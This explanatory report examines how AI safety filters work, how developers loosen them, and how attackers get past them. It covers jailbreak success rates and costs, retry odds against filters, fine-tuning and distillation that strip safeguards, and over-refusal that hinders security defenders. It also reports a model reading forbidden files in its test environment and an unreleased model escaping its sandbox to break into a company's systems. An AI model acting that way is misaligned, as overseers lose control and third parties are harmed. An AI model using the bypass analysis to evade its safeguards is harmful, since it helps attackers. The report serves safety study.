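# How third parties exploit AI models whose safety filters have been relaxed or removed

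## What are a model's safeguards, and how do they come to be relaxed or removed?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. The abilities that make a model useful to a biologist or a network engineer can also help someone who wants to make a weapon or break into a network. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures inside or around the model that stop or limit harmful use. Much of the public information about these safeguards comes from Anthropic's descriptions of its own Claude models.

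Safeguards also hinder legitimate work, so developers keep adjusting them and outsiders keep trying to get around them. A third party is anyone other than the developer who uses or attacks a model, including customers, contractors, criminals and states. The attack surface is the set of points where a third party can try to get harmful help.

### One request, four layers

In July 2026, Anthropic explained the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model using the example of a programmer who uploads the source code behind a company's website and asks a model to find security flaws in it. The task is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A maintainer who wants to repair the flaws may type the same request as an intruder who wants to exploit them. Anthropic named four kinds of protection: access controls, safety classifiers, safety training and monitoring after the fact.

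Access controls apply before the model sees a request, and they rely on what the developer knows about the account. The developer may know only that the account belongs to a member of the public, or it may have checked the credentials of the security team that uses it. Anthropic holds that for riskier security work, such as breaking into a network to test its defences, only who is doing the work and on whose authority separate legitimate use from harmful use. The text of a request cannot establish either. But access controls can be only as precise as the developer's knowledge of its customers. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

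The request next goes to a safety classifier, or filter, which is a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, describes a two-stage filter for cyber requests. First, a detector called a probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text, and passes on whatever seems related to cybersecurity. A trained language model then examines what the probe passes on, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for current users, the filters also check files, web search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. The filters can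 also stop an answer partway through.

Whether the filter blocks the programmer depends on Anthropic's rules, which have changed. In July the company sorted cyber requests into four bands, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. Flaw-finding fell into two of these bands. Looking for flaws that other tools could already find counted as low-risk, although the filters still blocked a large fraction of low-risk requests as a precaution. Looking for flaws that no other widely available model could find counted as high-risk, and Anthropic meant to block it. In September Anthropic introduced a simpler rule with Fable 5.1. The model will search source code for flaws for any user, including the programmer with the website code, but its filters block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which much software ships. Anthropic reasons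 that people who search binaries are more often attackers, because attackers lack the source code.

When the filters block a request, Anthropic usually reroutes it to an older, weaker Claude model and tells the user. The user then loses only the newer model's extra capability. That difference matters for uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other tools available. The system card reports that the filters fired consistently across Anthropic's cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like the older Claude Opus 4.8. The company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8. That conclusion holds for users whom the filters stop, but because the filters were active in the tests, the results are little evidence of the uplift for someone who gets past them.

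If the filter lets a request through, the model can still decline it. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests, so it might help a user find security flaws but refuse if the user then asks it to break into a named company. The model has to judge requests from the conversation, and users can lie. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser filters, was somewhat more willing than the company's Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. It also gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Refusals can evidently weaken a little from one version to the next, whether or not anyone intends it.

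The last safeguard is monitoring, which happens after the exchange is over. A single request to inspect a file looks innocent, but a few hundred of them may add up to preparations for an attack. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring business customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that span many requests. Monitoring can lead the developer to close an account or retrain a filter, but it cannot take back an answer the model has already given.

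Anthropic calls this combination of layers "defense in depth" and says that no single layer is a perfect defence. To obtain dangerous help, an attacker has to get past both the filter and the model's own training, then avoid notice for long enough to use it.

### Jailbreaks and filter errors

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of AI cloud services in *From Models to Services*. They treat refusal as a security property because the provider promises that the model will refuse certain requests, and some users deliberately try to make it comply.

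Jailbreaks vary widely in what they unlock. Anthropic describes minor ones, which unlock only requests that the filter blocked out of caution and that were probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, such as writing a working attack on a single kind of flaw. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours with a single technique. Developers worry about this kind most, because an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each step of an attack. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It says it aims to make them slow and costly enough to develop that it can find the serious ones first.

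Filters also fail when no one is attacking them. A false positive is a harmless request that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. For a given filter, a stricter setting generally produces fewer false negatives but more false positives. Developers of the most capable models have reason to accept this tradeoff and deliberately block a band of probably harmless requests, known as the safety margin. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because its tests suggested that the model could give a would-be weapon maker capabilities available nowhere else. The alternative, it says, was to delay the release by weeks or months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that benign requests tripped the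 filter and that sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

### Three routes to a weaker safeguard

A model's safeguards can become weaker in three ways. The developer may loosen the filter for everyone, the developer may lift safeguards for some users or some traffic, or an outsider may remove them from a model they can alter. A jailbreak is different because it bypasses a safeguard without changing it.

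Anthropic has taken both of the developer's routes with one model. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The two share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable passes higher-risk queries to lower-performing models, while Anthropic lifts some of the safeguards for Mythos and deploys it in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic has kept this pairing through two upgrades. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again presents one model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to all, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

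A developer can relax a safeguard for every user, as Anthropic did with Fable. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules that Fable's biology filter learns from, adding detailed exemptions for harmless uses, and retrained the filter. In the company's testing, this cut biology-related rerouting to a weaker model by about 85%. The filter now lets through most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolbook biology, but still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Anthropic relaxed the cyber filter in September. *Made with Fable 5.1*, published by the company, reports a 60% drop in false positives and attributes part of it to the new permission to look for flaws in software.

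That explanation combines two different changes. A filter can get better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, which helps honest users without necessarily helping attackers. Or the developer can decide to allow a task it used to block. Both changes reduce the number of blocked requests, but the second makes the task available to everyone, including people with bad intentions. Anthropic did some of each, and its 60% figure doesn't separate them.

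Anthropic made the other choice with Mythos, lifting safeguards for selected users. It does this through trusted access, a type of scheme that gives vetted users a model with fewer safeguards, and it chooses which safeguards to lift by subject. The biology programme it planned in June, for example, was to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. The September system card says in one passage that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards" but elsewhere refers to "more permissive" ones. The second description fits the evidence better, because in tests Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests at rates comparable to recent Claude models. Anthropic also has separate reduced-refusal or "helpful-only" versions, in which refusals were trained out or never trained in, and uses them in some of its risk tests.

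Developers can also loosen safeguards for a model when customers use it through a particular product. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos. Anthropic offered the product to all customers on its enterprise plan in September. Those customers benefit from the less restricted model but cannot ask it arbitrary questions directly.

Monitoring can be relaxed separately from the filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos requires 30 days of data retention by default, but exempts eligible members of the cyber programme who already have an agreement that Anthropic keeps none of their data. They may keep that agreement until a new system is ready to run the safety checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, some of the users with the loosest cyber filters may also leave Anthropic the least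 data to examine afterwards, so Anthropic has to rely more on vetting them.

An outsider who can alter a model can remove safeguards without the developer's permission. The clearest case is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Filters, account checks and monitoring normally run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy doesn't include them. The effects of refusal training are stored in the parameters, but further training can undo them. Customers can sometimes do the same to models that stay on the developer's servers, because some developers let them fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on their own examples. Zhou and colleagues list customers who upload examples to remove safety training as a distinct class of attacker. These attackers are in a weaker position than someone with a downloaded copy, because the altered model still runs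 on the developer's servers, where the developer can keep filtering and monitoring its use.

Distillation is another way to produce a model without safeguards. An outsider collects a strong model's answers in bulk, often through thousands of fake accounts, and trains another model on them. The new model gains some of the original's abilities, and its maker decides what safeguards it has. Anthropic cites this as a safety reason for blocking distillation, though it also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models.

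### Misuse by people and misbehaviour by models

All of these safeguards address people who want to do harm with a model. Anthropic's system card deals separately with a model that does something harmful or unauthorised of its own accord. Anthropic's filters "target misuse by bad actors", such as someone who wants help with a biological weapon or an attack on public infrastructure. The alignment assessment covers how the model behaves when nobody has requested anything harmful. In one case, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

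The two problems also need different remedies. A filter that blocks requests for weapons won't stop a model from taking unauthorised actions during an ordinary programming job, and a model that does only what its user asks can still do great damage if that user is a criminal. The problems overlap when a model complies with a harmful request that its training should have led it to refuse. Anthropic counts such compliance as misaligned behaviour in its automated tests, alongside deception by the model, so its overall misalignment score reflects both problems.

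## How does loosening a filter change what attackers can reach?

A safety classifier typically scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful, and the filter blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer picks. The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be weapon maker may ask about the same pathogen in nearly the same words. So wherever the developer sets the threshold, the filter blocks some harmless requests and misses some harmful ones. Raising the threshold lets more harmless requests through, but also more harmful ones.

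The size of the safety margin depends on where the filter starts blocking requests. In a diagram from June 2026, Anthropic arranged cyber requests along a line from plainly benign to plainly harmful, with ambiguous ones, such as searches for security flaws, in between. A filter with no margin would start blocking where the ambiguous requests begin. Anthropic starts earlier, among requests that are probably harmless, and for Fable 5 it started much earlier than for any previous model. The margin protects against minor jailbreaks, which get an attacker only slightly past the filter. A developer that narrows the margin gives up some of this protection, so the same jailbreak may now reach requests that could do harm.

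A developer can block fewer harmless requests by raising the filter's threshold or by building a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests. A better classifier can reduce both false positives and misses. The developer can also change the rules, as Anthropic did when it allowed flaw-finding. A retrained filter often combines new rules, a better classifier and a new threshold, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed.

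### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000,000 requests reach a filter and 100 of them are harmful. A strict filter misses 1% of the harmful requests and blocks 5% of the harmless ones. If the developer raises the threshold for blocking, the same filter might miss 5% of the harmful requests and block 0.75% of the harmless ones. A better classifier might also block only 0.75% of the harmless requests but still miss just 1% of the harmful ones.

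| | Strict filter | Same filter, looser threshold | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that pass | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 50,000 | about 7,500 | about 7,500 |
| Chance that an attacker succeeds within 50 independent tries | 39% | 92% | 39% |

Both changes cut false positives by 85%. If a developer announced only that figure, readers could not tell whether the number of harmful requests getting through had stayed the same or grown fivefold.

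The looser threshold blocks about 42,500 fewer harmless requests but lets four more harmful ones through, or roughly 10,600 fewer needless blocks for each extra miss. Loosening is worthwhile if one harmful answer typically does less damage than 10,600 needless blocks. That may well be true of a request for a spam email, but it is very unlikely to be true of serious help with a biological weapon. Developers therefore have reason to set different thresholds for different subjects.

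Loosening also has a small benefit for security. About one in 500 requests that the strict filter blocks is harmful, compared with about one in 80 at the looser threshold. Staff who review blocked requests for signs of an attack therefore have far fewer innocent ones to sort through.

Retries have the largest effect on what attackers can reach. If each try has a probability *p* of getting past the filter, and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 50 tries, that is 39% against the strict filter (*p* = 1%) and 92% against the looser one (*p* = 5%). On average, the attacker is blocked 99 times before the first success with the strict filter and 19 times with the looser one. Each block is a chance for the developer's monitoring to detect the attacker, so a looser filter also gives the monitoring fewer chances.

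Real tries are not independent. The formula overstates the danger from someone who keeps sending the same request, because they will tend to get the same result, and understates the danger from someone who learns from each block. The developer may also close the account well before the fiftieth try.

A second layer can make up for a looser filter, but only if it fails on different requests. Suppose two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, only 0.25% get past both, and an attacker with 50 tries succeeds about 12% of the time. If both layers miss the same requests, 5% still get through, and the chance over 50 tries is 92%, the same as with one layer. Two classifiers trained on similar examples may well miss the same requests. A check on who owns the account fails for different reasons than a text classifier, so the two are less likely to miss the same request.

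### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology, and what it changed

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's biology filters blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because it feared well-resourced groups would seek help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, its newest models, with no training for the task, beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The skill is useful in medicine, but Anthropic warned that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

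In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In terms of the worked example, Anthropic believed that a miss could now do more harm, so it set a much stricter filter threshold.

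Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters for all subjects combined triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Blocking varied widely by subject, however. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by an unnamed outsider, tried the launch filter on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard set of academic exams, and the filter blocked 43. It let through all 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics but blocked all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 of 15 on virology, 9 of 15 on college chemistry and 8 of 15 on college medicine. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

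The gap between school biology and virology could be chance, since each subject had only 15 questions. But the results leave little doubt that the launch filter treated schoolwork much like more sensitive material. Anthropic largely intended this, having chosen to block nearly all biology while it worked on a more precise filter.

Anthropic took comments from experts inside and outside the company for the August retraining, which produced the more precise filter. Its diagram shows that the change loosened the filter by moving the boundary towards the harmful end of the line, and the company says the classifier also got better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones.

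It is impossible to tell how much of each from what Anthropic published. It reported that fallbacks fell by about 85%, but gave no miss rate from before or after the change. It said only that it had checked that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. "Generally" could describe a filter that misses 1% of such requests or one that misses 5%, which is a large difference for an attacker who can keep trying. Anthropic did publish a figure of this sort for its cyber filter when it tightened it in late June, saying that the new version blocked one reported bypass technique more than 99% of the time.

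The 85% figure is ambiguous. Anthropic applied it in August to all biology-related fallbacks across its products, and in September to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Only the first count includes requests that the filter was right to stop. Both claims could be roughly true if ordinary health and school questions caused most of the fallbacks. The company's 60% figure for the cyber filter is also ambiguous, because Anthropic describes it in one place as a drop in false positives and in another as a drop in interventions per session.

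Even so, the August change probably gave attackers little. Textbooks already answer most of the health and school questions that the filter now lets through. Questions on research topics such as virology still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research or drug development. The main risk is that attackers will disguise dangerous requests as exempt ones. Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and each new exemption gives them another kind of harmless request to imitate. The best evidence on this risk would be a published figure for how often the filter misses disguised requests.

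A filter can sometimes become both more cautious and more convenient. According to the September system card, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's cyber filter a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, yet the filter produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, partly because it now allowed users to search for flaws. It still triggered more often than the filter on the less capable Opus 5. Requests for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's consent to test its defences, still go to a weaker model.

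### What strict filters cost legitimate users

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who writes as thezvi, defended the strict filters in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* in June. He argued that Anthropic was never going to offer a Fable that fell back only 1% of the time, so people who complained about the fallbacks should have compared Fable with having only Opus. This is a strong argument for a user who meets the filter now and then. It is much weaker for a biologist, for whom Fable at launch was little more than an expensive way of reaching Opus.

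Anthropic's own tests give a rough idea of how much the filters reduce programming performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming tasks that a model carries out by itself, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its filters on. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters, scored 60.9%. Strict filters also hinder outside evaluation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

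Security teams make the most pointed complaint. Writing for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title *The safety penalty* to refer to the time defenders lose when a model mistakes their work for an attack and, for example, refuses to analyze malware. After each refusal, an analyst has to do the job by hand, possibly during an intrusion.

Bianco's main example is a July 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for the test. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, and the switch delayed its response. Bianco points out that most organisations lack the expertise to make such a switch in an emergency.

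A single incident can't show how often this happens, and Bianco does not say how long the delay lasted. Bianco's claim that attackers suffer no penalty at all is true of those content with an open-weight model, but attackers who want the most capable closed models face the same filters as everyone else. More convincingly, Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready.

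*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) draws on 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend computer networks. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system (closing off ways into it) and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis.

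A model that refuses requests because they contain alarming words will turn away honest defenders who use those words and may help attackers who don't. Moving the refusal threshold reduces one of these errors only by increasing the other. A model that based refusals on the task instead of the vocabulary could reduce both.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* also found that models refused more often when users said they were authorized to do the work. The paper suggests that the models treated this justification as a sign of bad intent. The students, who did have permission, were therefore more likely to be refused if they said so. But anyone can make that claim, so a model that refused less often in response would be easy to fool.

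### Does refusing more make a model safer?

Two models can refuse equally often but differ greatly in what they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 141 prompts about protein design, arranged in 47 sets of three. The prompts in a set describe the same task and differ only in the biological target, which the researchers classed as benign, borderline or dual-use. In one set, the model has to design a protein that binds to a human receptor (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline) or a bacterial toxin (dual-use).

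In May 2026, researchers sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models, and a panel of three other AI models classified the answers. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The researchers measured how well each model distinguished dual-use prompts from benign ones using Youden's J, a standard statistic that here is the share of dual-use prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero.

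xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts. It probably refused more benign prompts without providing more protection, at least on this test. If a developer can tighten a safeguard without making it safer, it may also be able to loosen one without adding much risk.

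Youden's J is a limited guide to safety because it gives equal weight to a percentage point of misses and a percentage point of needless blocks. In the worked example, the strict filter scores 0.940 and the looser one 0.943, although the looser one lets through five times as many harmful requests. A high score is evidence of a good classifier, but it doesn't show that the developer has chosen the right threshold. Refusing the dual-use prompts isn't always correct, because legitimate scientists also do the kind of work they describe. So Weidener and colleagues added 15 prompts that any model ought to refuse, and three of the models failed to refuse even those.

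The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than elsewhere, although with so few models the plausible range is about 6 to 78. Of these refusals, 99.8% had the same reason code. The researchers take this as a sign that the refusals came from something in Anthropic's service around the model rather than from the model's judgment of each case. They ran their tests before Fable 5 came out, so the results do not describe its filters.

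A smaller test with five of the models showed an advantage of this bluntness. The researchers varied each model's standing instructions and measured how much its refusal rate changed. The rates of the two Anthropic models moved by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three moved by 26.7 to 86.7 points. If a safeguard depends so heavily on how a user frames the task, attackers may be able to get past it by changing the framing. An inflexible safeguard gives them less opportunity to do this, though it also frustrates honest users.

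### Visible and hidden safeguards

Developers also have to decide whether to tell users when a safeguard acts. Fable 5 announced its cyber and biology fallbacks from the start. But *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the original 319-page system card also described a safeguard that users could not see. When Fable detected a request related to building cutting-edge AI models, it would give a weaker answer. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

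The company worried about speeding up other AI developers who might not use adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it reasoned that a technical limit would also restrain those most willing to break the terms. The classifiers covered narrow areas, such as AI chip design and the systems that train very large models.

The policy drew fierce criticism. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" and thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Within about a day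 of the launch, Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. By 11 June it had revised the system card, and such requests now fall back openly to an Opus model.

Secrecy does have some value against attackers. An attacker who sees a block knows the attempt has failed and can try again immediately. The calculation for 50 tries assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. Someone who receives a deliberately poor answer may not know whether the safeguard acted or the model did badly, and may waste days on the result.

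But honest users can't tell when an answer has been weakened either. They may rely on it, and they can't report a false positive they never noticed. The developer then loses one of its main sources of information about the filter's errors, and outside testers can't count those errors at all. The student exam test and RefusalBench were possible only because blocks and refusals were visible. In medicine or network defence, a secretly weakened answer could also cause harm. The case for secrecy is therefore weakest in the subjects where Anthropic's filters block the most legitimate work.

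### Limiting the answer instead of the request

OpenAI has tried to make the choice between blocking and answering less stark by changing how it trains its models. It trained earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, illustrates the difficulty of judging intent with a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person asking might be planning a celebration, doing a school project or building a bomb.

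In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave o3, one of the company's earlier models, two similar questions that asked for the same technical details. The model refused the one that sounded suspicious and fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem. The cyber defence study found the same weakness, but here the error helped whoever chose the more professional wording.

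With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI began to train its models to judge the safety of their answers instead. The model can answer in full, decline and suggest alternatives, or give a safe completion, which is an answer that stays general and leaves out details that would make it dangerous. During training, each answer to a safety-related prompt earns a reward

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is a score for helpfulness and *s* a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. Because the scores multiply, a very helpful but plainly dangerous answer earns nothing. A curt refusal is safe but earns little. A general answer that is perfectly safe and has a helpfulness score of 0.6 earns 0.6, so the model learns to give as much help as it safely can. The helpfulness score also gives credit for pointing the user to a safe alternative.

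OpenAI changed its policy on crime to match. The policy used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A user who asks how car thieves operate can now get a broad overview of well-known methods. If a user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should still decline, even when the information itself would be harmless.

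Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and used an AI model to grade the responses. In the more controlled comparison, they trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was more helpful. It was also safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, except for a small decline on openly malicious requests about crime.

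In a second comparison, GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. The models differ in many other ways, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the new training. Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy also rated more of GPT-5's answers as safe (90%, against 85% of o3's), and they more often found GPT-5's answers the more helpful.

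The results from 620 prompts related to biological risk are the most informative about what an attacker could obtain. In the cleaner comparison, the safe-completion version was as safe as the version trained to refuse and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The researchers rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. An attacker who gets past GPT-5's training will therefore more often get an answer of little use, a difference that a miss rate doesn't capture because it counts every harmful answer equally.

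Unlike a higher threshold, this kind of loosening makes the model give away less in response to sensitive requests, even though it engages with more requests overall. It relies on the model to judge correctly how much detail is too much. The tests used a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic and graded each answer separately, so they reveal little about what a patient attacker could piece together from many permitted answers.

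Partial answers also make safeguards harder to measure from outside. Weidener and colleagues found that half of the 18 leading models they compared tended to respond to dual-use biology prompts with warnings and some help. Such a response could be a safe answer or dangerous advice with a warning attached. Counting refusals can't distinguish the two, so someone with the relevant expertise has to read the answers.

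## How well do the remaining safeguards hold, and what can a jailbroken model still do?

A model that refuses every plainly worded harmful request may still comply when an attacker rephrases it. In May 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request, but when the testers used jailbreaks, 98 to 100% of attempts succeeded in each subject (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, *Security Stress Test*, 2026).

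### Why refusal training fails

Researchers often give two reasons why jailbreaks work, both from a 2023 paper by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt. The first is that developers train a model on competing objectives, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. These aims seldom conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusing look like a failure to follow instructions. The model has learned both tendencies without a fixed rule for which comes first, so the wording of the prompt affects which one it follows.

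The other reason is that safety training covers a narrower range of text than capability training. A model learns its skills from text in many languages, styles and formats, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, most of which resemble ordinary requests. As a result, it can understand and answer many requests in unusual forms that it has not learned to refuse.

Developers can narrow this gap with more examples, but each more capable model can read more kinds of text, so the gap can open again. A separate filter has the same problem if the model it protects can read text that the filter can't. This may help explain why models don't become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more capable. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compared models' scores on a standard science exam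 with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, and AISI attributes the rest mostly to how much work the developer puts into its defences.

### Models that are easy to jailbreak

DeepSeek's defences took little work to defeat. FAR.AI estimates that its three jailbreaks would take an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of effort. The quickest was the most successful, with a 100% success rate. Someone had posted it on social media as an attack on the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one, so DeepSeek had evidently not fixed a publicly known weakness. FAR.AI sent its requests through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have filtered them, but any filtering made almost no difference.

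Struppek and colleagues found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. How much that helps an attacker depends on how good the model was to begin with. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the best models in April 2026. AISI put it four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Someone who spends a quarter of an hour on the jailbreak could therefore get roughly the help that leading models could give in the second half of 2025.

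Closed models can have weak safeguards too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 jailbreaks against four leading closed models. A program assembled 1,000 of the jailbreaks at random from known components, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The full test set had 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these subjects.

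| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference against the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random jailbreaks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. The cheapest subject to unlock was cyber on Grok 4.5, at $24. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), explains that these dollar figures measure the difficulty of finding a jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools, not market prices. It also argues that the gap is fixable, because every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend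 against.

Another Grok model, Grok 4.20, had the best score on RefusalBench, the protein-design test. Distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones when they are plainly worded is evidently a different skill from resisting disguised requests, and a developer can do well at one while neglecting the other.

The ranking may already be out of date. Fable 5 also entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom of an index kept by the security company F5, according to its *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (August 2026). But on F5's live *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, the newer Grok 4.7 High has since reached third place with a score of 93.31, just ahead of GPT-5.4. If the index is a fair guide, xAI closed much of the gap within months, which would support FAR.AI's view that the gap was fixable.

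### How much the strongest filters withstand

Finding no universal jailbreak is good evidence that a model resists common attacks, but many uncommon ones could still work. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen jailbreaks works, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all such jailbreaks would. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations of jailbreak components, so even with a success rate that low, about 300,000 could still work.

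FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because they cost too much to run on this scale, though it acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack of this type that produces universal jailbreaks against the strongest defences. Anthropic staff later ran it against the company's own biology filter on three Claude models, using 25 harmful prompts, and between 92% and 100% got through. The result shows that a filter that stops most known jailbreaks can still fail against a well-resourced attacker. But all three models came out before Fable 5 and its stricter filters, so it doesn't show that Fable 5 would fail in the same way.

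The time experts need to jailbreak a model is a better measure of a strong safeguard than their success rate, since AISI has eventually found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model, while experts needed more than seven hours on the later one and had to invent a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

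That fortyfold improvement applies to one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found it much easier to jailbreak the same models for other purposes, and some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Developers add filters for particular subjects, so a model can be poorly protected against questions about fraud even if it is well protected against questions about pathogens.

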